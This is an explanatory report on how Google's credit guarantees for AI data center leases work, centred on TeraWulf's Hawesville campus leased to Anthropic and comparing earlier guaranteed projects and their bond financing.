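# Google's credit backstop for TeraWulf's Anthropic data center in Hawesville, Kentucky

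## The parties and how a leased data center is financed

On 4 November 2026 TeraWulf, a bitcoin miner turned data center developer, disclosed that Google would support the rent of the AI company Anthropic at a campus TeraWulf is building in Hawesville, Kentucky. Google is providing a credit backstop, which is a financially strong company's promise to meet specified obligations of a weaker one if the weaker one fails to. *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Google signed three credit support agreements. They cover 20-year leases on three buildings, which will bring TeraWulf about $19 billion in total rent if Anthropic pays throughout. TeraWulf also announced that the construction company Fluor would build all three buildings.

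### Who does what

TeraWulf is the landlord. It controls the land and the power connection, must finance the buildings, and will run them once they are built. The company was founded in February 2021 and began as a bitcoin miner, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported in *锁定1276亿大单！谷歌出手担保，Anthropic算力提供方的巨型数据中心开建* (2026). It still mines some bitcoin in New York, but most of its revenue now comes from rent. Rent made up about 83% of its $76.2 million in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to its earnings call as reported in Griffin (2026), *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*. TeraWulf provides the building, electricity and cooling, but not the AI computing, for which the tenant brings its own machines.

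Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the tenant. Google, which Alphabet owns, guarantees Anthropic's rent but does not own or operate the campus. Fluor is the builder under an engineering, procurement and construction (EPC) contract, in which one firm designs a project, buys the equipment and does the construction.

Fluidstack rents out AI computing and leases buildings for it from developers such as TeraWulf. Google first used the backstop for Fluidstack's rent, in an arrangement that the law firm Paul, Weiss described in *TeraWulf to Expand AI Hosting Agreements With Fluidstack*. At Hawesville, TeraWulf deals directly with Anthropic, and Fluidstack has no part in the lease.

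### From loan to rent

A leased data center costs money for a year or more before it earns any. The developer puts in some money of its own, borrows the rest and builds. The tenant then installs its computers and starts paying rent. The developer uses that rent to pay the running costs it bears, then interest, then the debt itself, and keeps what remains.

Anthropic, the tenant, will spend more on the Hawesville data center than TeraWulf, the landlord. A filing in the Kentucky Public Service Commission's *TeraWulf Energy Plan Attachments* puts the buildings and permanent site infrastructure at $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion, which TeraWulf must fund, and the server racks and other computing equipment at about $10 billion, which Anthropic will pay. TeraWulf's November estimate for its share was somewhat higher, at $10 million to $12 million per megawatt, or $4.0 billion to $4.8 billion for the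 campus. TeraWulf's lenders are financing the buildings and infrastructure, not the chips, which lose value much faster than a substation does. Anthropic has a strong reason to keep paying rent on a building that holds about $10 billion of its equipment.

That estimate is in megawatts of critical IT load, the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overhead. Hawesville has access to up to 480 megawatts of gross power, and Anthropic's lease covers about 401 megawatts of critical IT load, or 84% of that. For Lake Hawkeye, a New York site that it may develop later, TeraWulf (2026) gave 400 megawatts gross and about 320 critical, or 80%. At a joint venture in Abernathy, Texas, the figures were 240 and 168, or 70%. Anyone comparing projects by cost or rent per megawatt therefore has to check whether the developer used gross or critical megawatts.

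Rent on a data center building starts in stages, because the building contains several data halls, each a room of computers, and the developer hands them over one by one. The commencement date is the date on which the developer delivers a hall and rent for that hall begins. For example, building CB-4 at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in New York has four halls and 168 megawatts of critical IT load, or about 42 megawatts a hall if they are equal. In early November 2026, the tenant's equipment was in place and switched on in two of the halls, and TeraWulf expected rent for those two to begin shortly. The other two were due later in the quarter.

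Interest, unlike rent, accrues from the day the developer draws the money. TeraWulf plans to deliver the Hawesville halls between late 2027 and the second quarter of 2028, so anything it borrows at the end of 2026 will accrue about a year of interest before Anthropic owes any rent, and somewhat more before Anthropic owes the full rent.

### Why lenders study the tenant

TeraWulf could in principle borrow in its own name. Lenders would then assess the whole company, which is changing its line of business, and few would advance several billion dollars more on its financial record alone. In the second quarter of 2026, its interest expense was $56.4 million and its revenue was $44.8 million. At the end of June it had $7.9 billion of liabilities and only $148 million of equity. Those figures make the company look weaker than it is, because $1.8 billion of the liabilities was the accounting value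 of warrants (rights to buy its shares at a set price), and TeraWulf held about $3.0 billion in cash.

Developers therefore use project financing. They set up a company for one project, and that company borrows, pledges the project's assets as security and repays the loan from the project's income. When TeraWulf arranged a short-term loan in March 2026, for example, the borrower was Raylan Data LLC, a subsidiary that later signed the Anthropic lease. This structure keeps one project's debts largely separate from the rest of the group. It also gives the lender less to assess, because Raylan Data has one campus and one tenant and can repay its debts if Anthropic pays its rent.

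The developer's quality still matters because it has to finish the buildings and keep them powered and cooled for 20 years, and a tenant will not pay for a hall that does not work. But once the halls are running, the tenant's credit matters most. Data Center Frontier, in *TeraWulf’s $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test*, called long leases with creditworthy tenants "generally essential" to raising construction loans and project bonds.

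Credit rating firms put that judgment on a scale. Investment grade means a rating of at least BBB- from Fitch or S&P, or Baa3 from Moody's, and indicates that a borrower is unlikely to default. Bonds rated lower are called high-yield or junk bonds, and they pay more interest because they are riskier. Their ratings typically run from BB down to CCC, as Bloomberg noted in *Google-Linked TeraWulf Seeks $3 Billion Debt for Data Center* (2025). The distinction matters because many insurers and pension funds buy few junk bonds.

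Anthropic's credit rating is a bigger difficulty than its cash. It raised about $81 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *TeraWulf Plans $5 Billion Bond Sale*), but the investment firm Blackstone has told investors that an investment-grade rating may not follow immediately. A rating firm has to judge whether a young company in a fast-moving industry will still be paying its bills many years from now, and the money raised this year is only part of the evidence. TeraWulf evidently saw the problem early, because when it announced the lease in July, it said it expected a party with an investment-grade rating to back the lease, without naming that party (TeraWulf, 2026).

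Google's support does not make the project's own debt investment grade. TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion of bonds in October 2025 with some support from Google, and Moody's and Fitch rated them Ba2 and BB, two steps below investment grade, as Bloomberg reported in *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025). Investors still placed more than $10 billion of orders. The ratings cover the risk of the whole venture, including the chance that the buildings are never ready for a tenant to owe rent.

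### Late buildings, lost tenants, empty sites

The first risk is construction. Before computers can be installed at the old aluminum smelter site in Hawesville, TeraWulf and Fluor must assemble transformers, switchgear, cooling systems, backup generators and a large workforce. Data Center Frontier judged that the schedule left little margin for delay. Cost overruns would require more borrowing, and a delay would let interest accumulate before rent begins. Moadel reported that Google's guarantee takes effect only after the last data hall under each lease reaches its commencement date. Until then, TeraWulf and its lenders bear the construction risk, except for any share that the EPC contract shifts to Fluor.

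After delivery, the risk is that the tenant stops paying rent, which a rent guarantee addresses. Constellation Research, in *Anthropic inks 20-year lease with TeraWulf* (2026), observed that the deal assumes Anthropic will still be around, and much larger, in 20 years. The $19 billion does depend on that assumption, but bondholders need less. TeraWulf's October 2025 bonds fall due in 2030, and holders of bonds like these need only a few years of rent, provided TeraWulf can then borrow again to repay them. The next lender would face the same risk over the remaining years of the lease.

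The argument that TeraWulf could lease the building to another tenant if Anthropic left rests on the site's electricity supply. The smelter drew roughly 480 megawatts for forty years, and TeraWulf's technology chief, Nazar Khan, told Data Center Frontier that the site already had five independent transmission lines. Developers elsewhere wait years for connections of that size. Jed Dorsheimer, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, made the general argument that power is the constraint on AI computing and that TeraWulf's reuse of industrial sites suits current conditions. William Blair has a financial interest in TeraWulf, since it trades the company's shares and expects or intends to seek banking fees from it, but large power connections are indeed scarce.

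Relying on that scarcity is risky because Anthropic would be most likely to default in a slump across the AI industry, when other companies would also be giving up space. A lender therefore cannot treat losing the tenant and having difficulty replacing it as independent risks.

Investors were nervous in October 2026, as warnings spread that some half-built data centers would end up without tenants or power. TeraWulf's chief executive, Paul Prager, responded that the company secures power, fixed-price construction contracts, a tenant with investment-grade backing and financing before it builds. "We may move dirt early, but we don't build on spec," Prager wrote, as quoted in Moadel (2026), *TeraWulf Jumps 7% as CEO Pushes Back on Stranded Data Center Fears*. Hawesville fits that description only loosely. By early November it had a tenant and a builder, and pilings were going in, but TeraWulf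 and Fluor were still settling the guaranteed maximum price, and TeraWulf had not yet raised the main project debt. Prager's response also addresses the risk of never finding a tenant, so it has little bearing on the risk that a tenant fails in year six.

### What a guarantee is worth: an invented example

Suppose a project company borrows $1 billion for five years against the rent of a tenant with no credit rating. For simplicity, it pays only interest until it repays the whole loan at the end. Lenders are unsure of the tenant, so they ask for 9%, or $90 million a year. If a company with excellent credit promises to cover any rent the tenant fails to pay, the lenders accept 7%, or $70 million a year. The guarantee saves the project company $20 million a year in interest, or $100 million over the life of the loan.

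The guarantor will want something for this. Whatever yearly fee it charges comes out of the $20 million:

| Arrangement | Interest per year | Fee per year | Total per year | Saving left to the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | $90 million | none | $90 million | none |
| Guarantee, fee of 0.5% of the loan | $70 million | $5 million | $75 million | $15 million |
| Guarantee, fee of 1% | $70 million | $10 million | $80 million | $10 million |
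| Guarantee, fee of 2% | $70 million | $20 million | $90 million | none |

The guarantor and the project split the saving evenly if the fee is 1%, but a 2% fee gives the guarantor all of it and leaves the project no better off than if it had borrowed without the guarantee.

The guarantor also has a minimum fee it would accept. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance each year that the tenant defaults, and expects to lose $500 million in a default, even after finding some use for the building. Its expected loss is then $5 million a year, and any fee between $5 million and $20 million leaves both parties better off. A guarantee can be profitable only if the guarantor differs from the lenders in some way, because lenders who saw the same odds and the same loss would not have asked for an extra $20 million. The guarantor may know the tenant better, or it may be able to fill an empty data center with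 its own computers, which a bond fund cannot do.

The borrower may be able to pass the fee on to the tenant. TeraWulf's finance chief, Patrick Fleury, said on the November call that the cost of Google's support at Hawesville is recoverable from the tenant. If the developer in the invented project passed on a $10 million fee in the same way, it would keep the full $20 million and the tenant would be $10 million a year worse off, unless the two had agreed on a lower rent to compensate.

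The example assumes the guarantee applies from the first day, but real loans can differ in ways that matter for Hawesville. If the guarantee begins only when the halls are running, a project that finishes six months late owes $35 million of interest at 7% for those months, with no rent from the delayed halls and no claim on the guarantor. Lenders who anticipate this will lower the rate by less than the full two points. Some projects, however, could not borrow $1 billion against an unrated tenant at any rate, and for them the guarantee is worth much more than $20 million a year.

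## August to December 2025: Google's first guarantees for TeraWulf

In August 2025, about eleven months before TeraWulf announced the Anthropic lease at Hawesville, Google agreed to support Fluidstack's rent at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in western New York. TeraWulf published the form of contract it used there and has since finished the first building it covers, so Lake Mariner shows how Google wrote such a guarantee and when it starts.

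### Three leases in five days

On 14 August 2025 TeraWulf announced two ten-year leases with Fluidstack for buildings CB-3 and CB-4, which together would have more than 200 megawatts of critical IT load. TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) put the contracted revenue at about $3.7 billion, an average of $370 million a year. TeraWulf expected about $315 million of that annual revenue to remain after the buildings' operating expenses, property taxes and insurance.

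Google agreed to back $1.8 billion of Fluidstack's obligations. In return, TeraWulf gave Google warrants to buy 41,011,803 shares at one cent each, or about $410,000 in total. TeraWulf described the shares as a stake of about 8%.

Four days later, Fluidstack leased a third building, CB-5, which was to add 160 megawatts. TeraWulf (2025) announced that Google would provide another $1.4 billion of support for this lease and receive warrants on another 32.5 million shares. That brought Google's support to $3.2 billion and its potential stake in TeraWulf to about 14%. Cooley, the law firm that advised Fluidstack, valued the three leases at about $6.7 billion over their first ten years, and about $16 billion if Fluidstack uses its options to extend them (*Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements*, 2025).

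*TeraWulf Seeks $3.5 Billion to Build Data Center for Anthropic* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses capacity at Lake Mariner through Fluidstack. If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack might be unable to pay TeraWulf, which could then turn to Google. Google was therefore exposed to Anthropic's finances at Lake Mariner before it directly guaranteed Anthropic's rent at Hawesville.

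### What Google owes if Fluidstack stops paying

Google's $3.2 billion is 48% of the $6.7 billion in contracted revenue. If Fluidstack defaults, the amount Google owes depends on when the default happens and how much equipment is in the building by then, so it is not a fixed 48% of the missed payments.

Under the contract for CB-3 and CB-4, Google has to act if Fluidstack fails to pay rent and does not put that right in time, or if it becomes insolvent. TeraWulf's project company, Akela Data, notifies Google, which has 30 days to check the facts. There are then two possible outcomes:

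- Google takes over the lease. It pays the overdue rent, replaces Fluidstack as the tenant and owes the rent from then on.
- Google lets the lease end and pays a termination fee.

The contract restricts Google's choice between the fee and taking over the lease, although TeraWulf's summary presents it as a free choice. Google can choose the fee only if the default comes after the first six years of the lease, or if the equipment installed in the building could draw less than half of the agreed power. Otherwise, it must take over the lease. If Google does not reply within the 30 days, the contract treats it as having chosen the fee if it is available and the takeover if not.

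The dollar cap applies to the fee Akela can charge, which is limited by a schedule based on the date the lease ends. TeraWulf left that schedule out of its public filing, but the $1.8 billion is presumably the highest total for the two buildings. If Google takes over the lease instead, its cost appears to have no such cap, because it then owes all the rent as it comes due. However, Google would also gain a right to end the lease early, on terms TeraWulf did not publish. The price of ending it early may bring Google's total cost back to near the cap.

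BitcoinMiningStock's *TeraWulf, Inc. Q2 FY2025 Earnings Call* (2025), a summary of the August 2025 call, describes the guarantee as about six years of protection. That matches the six-year rule. It also roughly matches the guarantee's dollar amount, since $1.8 billion equals 5.7 years of the $315 million TeraWulf expected to keep each year, though only 4.9 years of the full average rent.

If Google pays the fee, the money goes straight into an account agreed with TeraWulf's lenders. In return, Google gets a share of Akela, the project company, equal to the fee divided by the total cost of developing the property. TeraWulf estimated that cost at $8 million to $10 million per megawatt, or $1.6 billion to $2.0 billion for 200 megawatts. On those figures, a fee close to $1.8 billion would repay TeraWulf's bondholders but give Google most of Akela, so TeraWulf's shareholders would lose most of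 their interest in the buildings.

The contract also lets Google cover missed rent as it comes due and postpone its decision if Fluidstack is short of cash but still solvent. Akela must meanwhile pursue Fluidstack for the money and pass on whatever it recovers. If Fluidstack catches up, the lease continues as before.

If Fluidstack breaks the lease other than by failing to pay rent or becoming insolvent, Google may take over the lease but does not have to. If it does, it must offer up to 12 more months in the building, on commercially reasonable terms, to any Fluidstack customer that buys at least 200 megawatts and still has equipment there. After that, Google could keep the space for its own computers.

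### A cap the size of the debt

TeraWulf described the $1.8 billion as support for "project-related debt financing", and the sizes of the later deals are consistent with that description. Google's backing for Lake Mariner totaled $3.2 billion, the same amount as TeraWulf's project bond in October. At Abernathy, the Texas joint venture, the guarantee and the bond were both about $1.3 billion.

This explains why the guarantee covers only half the rent, since bondholders do not need all ten years of it. The rest pays TeraWulf's running costs and profit, and Google had no reason to insure the profit. The ratio of Google's support to contracted revenue therefore does not measure how safe the bonds are.

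The match does not fully protect even bondholders. They are owed interest on top of the principal, and they could wait three months for the money from a termination fee. After Google's 30 days, Akela has up to 45 days to send the termination notice and invoice, and Google then has 15 days to pay.

### Why the October bond was still junk

TeraWulf's finance chief said in September 2025 that the company expected to raise about $3 billion. On 16 October, WULF Compute, the TeraWulf subsidiary that owns Akela, priced $3.2 billion of 7.75% secured notes due in 2030. The Energy Mag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025) called it the largest debt financing by a bitcoin miner for AI expansion. Interest on the notes is $248 million a year, compared with average rent of about $670 million a year from the three Fluidstack leases once all the buildings are running.

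Demand for the bonds was heavy, but their Ba2 and BB ratings were still junk. Bloomberg had reported in September that rating firms were considering ratings from BB to CCC, so TeraWulf got the top of that range. Google's own credit rating is far higher, and the gap shows how much of the project's risk the guarantee did not cover.

Moody's explained its reasoning in *Bringing transparency to large scale AI data center financing*. It counted the long leases on most of the capacity, including those that Google backs, as a strength. It weighed that strength against construction risk, dependence on a few tenants, and experience in the sector.

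Construction probably mattered most, because Google's support for a building starts only on that building's commencement date. When WULF Compute sold the bonds, it had not finished any of the three buildings Fluidstack was to rent. Until those dates, the bonds gave investors two weaker substitutes for Google's support.

The first was a completion guarantee from the parent company, TeraWulf, which promised to give WULF Compute whatever money it needed to finish the buildings on time (TeraWulf, 2025). But TeraWulf had only $713 million in cash at the end of September 2025, and a bad overrun would strain TeraWulf as well as WULF Compute.

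The second was Google's warrants, which Google pledged to the lenders until completion. If the project failed during construction, the lenders could take the warrants and turn them into TeraWulf shares. At TeraWulf's late-September share price, the warrants were worth about $840 million, a quarter of the bond. They would probably have been worth much less when the lenders needed them, because a failure at TeraWulf's main campus would have sunk the company's share price.

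TeraWulf had little experience as a data center landlord. At the end of September 2025, Lake Mariner had 22.5 megawatts of computing capacity switched on for tenants, and the company had just received its first rent, $7.2 million for the quarter (TeraWulf, 2025). The bond was to help pay for buildings with more than fifteen times that computing capacity.

Moody's also listed the contract terms that protect bondholders. WULF Compute must repay some of the principal before 2030, keep a reserve for debt payments, and observe limits on new borrowing. The reserve could cover debt payments for at least part of the wait for a termination fee. Rent goes into a controlled account (a lockbox), from which the company must make payments in a fixed order. These terms make it more likely that rent reaches the bondholders, but the company would still collect no rent from an unfinished building.

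According to an analysis on Longport, Hut 8, another developer, later obtained an investment-grade rating for a Louisiana project with a comprehensive lease guarantee from Google, a construction contract with capped costs and no right for the tenant to leave. This suggests that TeraWulf would have needed similar terms to get that rating.

### Abernathy: less support and no warrants

TeraWulf and Fluidstack announced a joint venture on 28 October 2025 to build a 168-megawatt data center in Abernathy, Texas. Fluidstack would be one of the two owners and the tenant for 25 years. If Fluidstack failed, the project would lose both its tenant and a partner, so an outside guarantor was especially useful to lenders.

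Google agreed to back about $1.3 billion of Fluidstack's rent, out of about $9.5 billion in contracted revenue. This time TeraWulf issued no shares or warrants (TeraWulf, 2025). TeraWulf also gained the exclusive right to take a stake of up to 51% in Fluidstack's next project of about the same size (Cooley, *Fluidstack Announces Joint Venture With TeraWulf*, 2025).

In December, the joint venture's borrowing company, Flash Compute, offered $1.28 billion in five-year notes, Bloomberg Law reported in *Morgan Stanley Offers More Junk Debt for Google-Tied Project* (2025). The final amount was $1.3 billion at 7.25%, according to Cahill (2025), the law firm that represented the initial purchasers.

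| | Lake Mariner (three Fluidstack leases) | Abernathy |
|---|---|---|
| Lease term | 10 years | 25 years |
| Contracted revenue | $6.7 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Average rent per year | $670 million | $380 million |
| Google's support | $3.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Support as a share of contracted revenue | 48% | 14% |
| Support in years of average rent | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Project bond | $3.2 billion at 7.75% | $1.3 billion at 7.25% |
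| TeraWulf warrants for Google | about 73.5 million shares | none |

Google's guarantee equals 14% of the contracted revenue at Abernathy, compared with 48% at Lake Mariner. Much of the difference arises because the Abernathy lease is 15 years longer, which adds rent that a five-year bond does not depend on. Measured in years of average rent, Abernathy has about 70% of Lake Mariner's cover. At both sites, the guarantee covers somewhat more years of rent early in the lease, because rents start below the average and rise annually.

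Flash Compute paid half a percentage point less than WULF Compute had two months earlier, which shows that a project could borrow on similar terms without TeraWulf giving Google any warrants. The lower rate is not evidence that investors preferred this version of the guarantee, because the two bonds also differ in size, site and ownership, and market conditions may have changed.

### CB-3 and the start of Google's support

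None of Google's support at Lake Mariner was in force until early July 2026, when TeraWulf finished handing over CB-3, meeting the conditions for $600 million of it (TeraWulf). CB-3 is the smallest of the three buildings, with a capacity of 42 megawatts. The Block's *TeraWulf’s HPC leasing revenue jumps 52%, widening lead over bitcoin mining* dated the handover to early June, but TeraWulf's date fits its figures better, because TeraWulf was not yet earning rent on the building's full capacity on 30 June.

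Those figures also show that Google's support began only when TeraWulf had delivered all of CB-3. At the end of June, TeraWulf was earning rent on 81 megawatts. Another tenant, Core42, accounted for 60 of them, so the other 21 must have been the half of CB-3 that Fluidstack was already renting. If Fluidstack had failed in June, the $600 million would not have been available.

The other $2.6 billion, 81% of the total, still depended on CB-4 and CB-5. CB-4 was due by the end of 2026, and TeraWulf expected to begin delivering CB-5 in early 2027. If Google's support for CB-4 follows the pattern of CB-3, it will start when the last of CB-4's four halls is ready.

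By February 2026 the schedule had slipped slightly, and TeraWulf (2026) expected to power up CB-3 in mid-May and CB-5 in the fourth quarter. It said it had worked with its tenants to add equipment beyond the original lease specifications, and had reordered some construction milestones as a result. TeraWulf's *Development timeline on track at WULF Compute* (2026) still listed May for CB-3, but the handover came in July, and CB-5 slipped into 2027.

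Delays of a few weeks or months are common in construction, and interest on the October bond accrues at about $20 million a month. Roughly $170 million had accrued by the time CB-3 was complete.

### The warrants' growing cost

TeraWulf paid for the Lake Mariner guarantees in warrants that let Google buy its shares for one cent each, so each warrant is worth the share price less a cent. TeraWulf records the warrants as a liability and revalues them every quarter. When its share price rises, the liability grows, and TeraWulf books the increase as a loss. With about 73.6 million warrants outstanding, each $1 rise in the share price adds about $74 million to that loss.

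| Date | Warrant liability | Value per Google warrant | Charge for the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | $840 million | $11.41 | $425 million* |
| 31 December 2025 | $845 million | $11.48 | $5 million |
| 31 March 2026 | $1,061 million | $14.42 | $216 million |
| 30 June 2026 | $1,817 million | $24.69 | $756 million |

*Includes changes in the value of other derivatives.

TeraWulf recorded by far the largest charge in the second quarter of 2026, when the value of each warrant rose by $10.27. The $756 million charge accounted for most of the company's $940 million net loss, but TeraWulf paid no cash for it. If the share price falls, TeraWulf books a gain. On 5 August, for example, the shares closed at $18.07, according to Simply Wall St's *TeraWulf (WULF) Stock Faces Valuation Strain Despite Expanding AI Leases* (2026). At that price the warrants were worth about $1.33 billion,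 nearly $490 million less than at the end of June.

TeraWulf has issued warrants to other investors as well, and the clearest evidence of whose warrants make up the $1.82 billion is in the September 2025 balance sheet. The current part of the warrant liability was $467.9 million, or $11.41 for each of the 41,011,803 warrants for CB-3 and CB-4. At the same value per warrant, the long-term part, $371.6 million, represents about 32.6 million warrants, in line with the 32.5 million that TeraWulf had announced for CB-5. Google's warrants therefore account for the whole liability.

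Later figures also suggest that the liability consists only of what TeraWulf owes Google for the Lake Mariner guarantees. The liability at the end of 2025 plus the revaluation charges for the first half of 2026 exactly equals the June liability, which suggests that Google had exercised none of its warrants and that TeraWulf had added no others to the total. Investors paid TeraWulf $7.0 million in that half-year to exercise warrants, but those cannot have been Google's, since Google could exercise all of its warrants for about $0.7 million.

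TeraWulf's other shareholders will own a smaller part of the company once Google exercises its warrants. Google's potential stake has also shrunk, because TeraWulf sold $1.2 billion of new shares in the first half of 2026. By the end of June, Google's 73.6 million shares would have made up about 13% of the company, not counting any shares that TeraWulf may issue to holders of its convertible notes. If those holders convert their notes into shares, the number of shares that Google can buy under the CB-3 and CB-4 warrants rises in proportion, which partly protects Google from dilution.

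Google can exercise the warrants for each of those two buildings from the building's commencement date or an outside completion date, whichever comes first, until 13 August 2030. If TeraWulf's delays push commencement past the outside date, Google can exercise the warrants for a building whose rent it does not yet have to guarantee, although the lenders' pledge still limits what Google can do with them.

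Whether TeraWulf paid too much depends on the date of the valuation. Subtracting the $425 million charge from the $840 million liability in September 2025 gives a value of about $415 million for the warrants when TeraWulf granted them, or somewhat more if other derivatives caused part of the charge. Spread over the bond's five years, $415 million is about 2.6% a year of the $3.2 billion borrowed. The guarantee would have had to cut the interest rate by at least that much to pay for itself within the life of the bond, unless TeraWulf could not have borrowed the money without it. That is quite possible, because the company had $713 million in cash and one quarter of rental income.

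By June 2026 the same warrants were worth 57% of the maximum amount Google had agreed to support. A cash fee would not have grown with TeraWulf's share price. The rising price also benefited TeraWulf's other shareholders, and the projects that Google's support helped finance may have caused part of the rise. But the warrants gave Google a share of TeraWulf's success as well as a payment for taking on risk, and that share turned out to be very expensive.

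### Selling the Abernathy stake

In July 2026 TeraWulf agreed to sell its 50.1% interest in the Abernathy joint venture for about $530 million in cash. It had invested $450 million during 2025, after raising money for it with interest-free notes, and valued the stake at $424 million in its June accounts. The sale would return about $80 million more than TeraWulf had invested, before the data center had been delivered. Prager said the company would move capital to larger projects where it had more control over the infrastructure and the customer relationship. Also in July, TeraWulf announced the Anthropic lease at Hawesville, where it would own the campus and deal directly with the tenant instead of sharing ownership with it, as it had at Abernathy.

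## September 2025 to late 2026: Google's guarantees for other developers

TeraWulf was the first of at least five developers to raise money with Google's support. Between September 2025 and July 2026, Google also agreed to back leases at four projects in which TeraWulf has no stake: Cipher's Barber Lake in Texas, Hut 8's River Bend in Louisiana, Meridian Arc in Indiana, and a Nexus campus in Hubbard, Texas. By the end of September 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, had signed $48 billion of such guarantees.

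### Barber Lake and River Bend

Cipher, another bitcoin miner, got terms much like those at Lake Mariner. On 25 September 2025 it leased 168 megawatts of critical IT load at Barber Lake to Fluidstack in a ten-year deal worth about $3 billion. Cipher Mining (2025) announced that Google would back $1.4 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and receive about 5.4% of Cipher. The stake consists of warrants to buy about 24 million shares, according to the law firm Davis Polk's summary, *Cipher Mining 168 MW, 10-year AI hosting agreement with Fluidstack*. Google's support equals 47% of the contracted revenue, or 4.7 years of average rent, compared with 48% and 4.8 years at Lake Mariner.

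Fluidstack later leased the rest of the site, and Cipher sought another $333 million to build it, according to The Block's *Cipher Mining lands full-site Fluidstack lease*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study of how Anthropic and its suppliers raise money for data centers, puts the project's eventual debt at $1.733 billion. Subtracting the $333 million leaves $1.4 billion, the amount Google had first agreed to support, so Cipher's lenders, like TeraWulf's, apparently wanted a guarantee as large as their loan.

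Hut 8, which also began in bitcoin mining, obtained a much broader guarantee from Google. On 17 December 2025 it leased 245 megawatts at River Bend to Fluidstack in a 15-year deal worth $7.0 billion, with rent rising 3% a year. The lease is "triple net", so the tenant pays property costs such as taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of rent. Hut 8 (2025) announced that Google's backstop covers Fluidstack's obligations for the full 15 years. The backstop covers the costs Hut 8 passes on to the tenant as well as the rent, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana*. Hut 8 described the guarantee by its coverage and length, whereas TeraWulf and Cipher had each given a dollar limit.

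The longer guarantee allowed Hut 8 to sell notes that it will repay gradually out of the rent, with no large sum due at the end. TeraWulf, by contrast, will probably have to borrow again in 2030 to repay most of its Lake Mariner bond. Hut 8 closed the sale in April 2026, issuing $3.25 billion of notes that pay 6.192% and mature in 2042 (Hut 8, 2026). Its investors will not be fully repaid until then, so they needed a guarantee that would last about as long as the debt. The notes run for 16.5 years and the lease for 15, which leaves about a year and a half for construction.

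S&P and Fitch rated the notes BBB-, the lowest investment grade (Chowdhry, 2026, *Hut 8*). That is two steps above the BB that Fitch gave TeraWulf's Lake Mariner bond and eight steps below the AA+ that S&P gives Alphabet. Google's guarantee contributed to the rating, but so did Hut 8's capped construction costs and binding lease, which Longport described.

Hut 8 borrowed 95% of the project's cost, which the law firm Milbank (2026) called the highest share ever for a bond on this type of data center. Hut 8 used about $184 million of the proceeds to recover money it had already invested. That left very little of its own money to absorb losses before the lenders did, so they relied more on the lease and the guarantee.

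### Indiana and Texas in 2026

As in TeraWulf's Abernathy project, Fluidstack is both the tenant and a part owner of Meridian Arc. New Project Media's *Data center start-up Potentia behind 2.1 GW Indiana project* gives Fluidstack's share as 49.9%. A company related to Coatue, an investment firm that also owns part of Anthropic, holds the other 50.1%. The partners plan two data centers with about 430 megawatts of critical IT load.

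In April 2026, Meridian Arc HoldCo sold $5.7 billion of five-year notes at 6.25%, with Google supporting the lease. Cahill (2026) called the offering the largest high-yield bond yet for a data center project. Some of the proceeds were to buy the site's roughly 140 acres of land, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on Meridian Arc HoldCo’s US$5.7 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026).

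Meridian Arc and River Bend borrowed in the same month at almost the same rate, 6.25% and 6.192%. But River Bend borrowed for more than three times as long, and lenders normally charge more for longer loans. So the 0.06-point gap understates how much safer investors thought River Bend was.

Until then, Fluidstack had been the only tenant. In June 2026, however, Anthropic was planning to lease and manage data centers itself and had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements totaling over a gigawatt. It was asking Google to back the rent, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information.

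The Hubbard financing followed at the end of July. Quartz (2026), drawing on CNBC and Reuters, reported that Google would guarantee four leases that Anthropic had signed with the developer Nexus Data Centers, as well as Anthropic's contracts to buy electricity from a 1.6-gigawatt gas plant on the site. The site depends on that plant, so a lender would worry about unpaid power bills as well as unpaid rent. Nexus was borrowing $14 billion through a bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower expects to replace with longer-term debt, and was also arranging a revolving credit line. The Energy Mag's *Nexus Seeks $15B for Anthropic Texas AI Data Center With Google Backstop* put the whole financing at $15 billion.

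Google expected to receive about 20% of the data center and power project in return. It reportedly gave only as much support as the lenders required. These terms are less certain than those at Barber Lake and River Bend, where the developers announced the deals themselves. Anthropic and Nexus declined to comment on Hubbard, and Google did not respond.

### How the terms changed

The table puts these four projects beside TeraWulf's three. The megawatts for Lake Mariner and the debt for the Fluidstack sites follow Epoch AI.

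| Project and developer | Date | Critical IT load | Tenant and lease | Contracted revenue | Google's support | What Google receives | Project debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York (TeraWulf) | Aug 2025 | 378 MW | Fluidstack, 10 years | $6.7 billion | $3.2 billion | Warrants, about 14% of TeraWulf | $3.2 billion at 7.75%, Ba2/BB |
| Barber Lake, Texas (Cipher) | Sept 2025 | 168 MW, later 207 MW | Fluidstack, 10 years | $3.0 billion for the first 168 MW | $1.4 billion for the first 168 MW | Warrants, about 5.4% of Cipher | $1.4 billion, plus $333 million for the expansion |
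| Abernathy, Texas (TeraWulf and Fluidstack) | Oct 2025 | 168 MW | Fluidstack, 25 years | $9.5 billion | $1.3 billion | No TeraWulf shares or warrants | $1.3 billion at 7.25%, junk |
| River Bend, Louisiana (Hut 8) | Dec 2025 | 245 MW | Fluidstack, 15 years | $7.0 billion | Rent and related costs for 15 years | Unclear | $3.25 billion at 6.192%, BBB- |
| Meridian Arc, Indiana (Fluidstack and partner) | Apr 2026 | 430 MW | Fluidstack, term unclear | Unclear | Amount unclear | Unclear | $5.7 billion at 6.25%, junk |
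| Hubbard, Texas (Nexus) | July 2026 | Unclear | Anthropic, four leases | Unclear | Rent and power contracts, as far as lenders required | About 20% of the project (expected) | $14 billion bridge loan |
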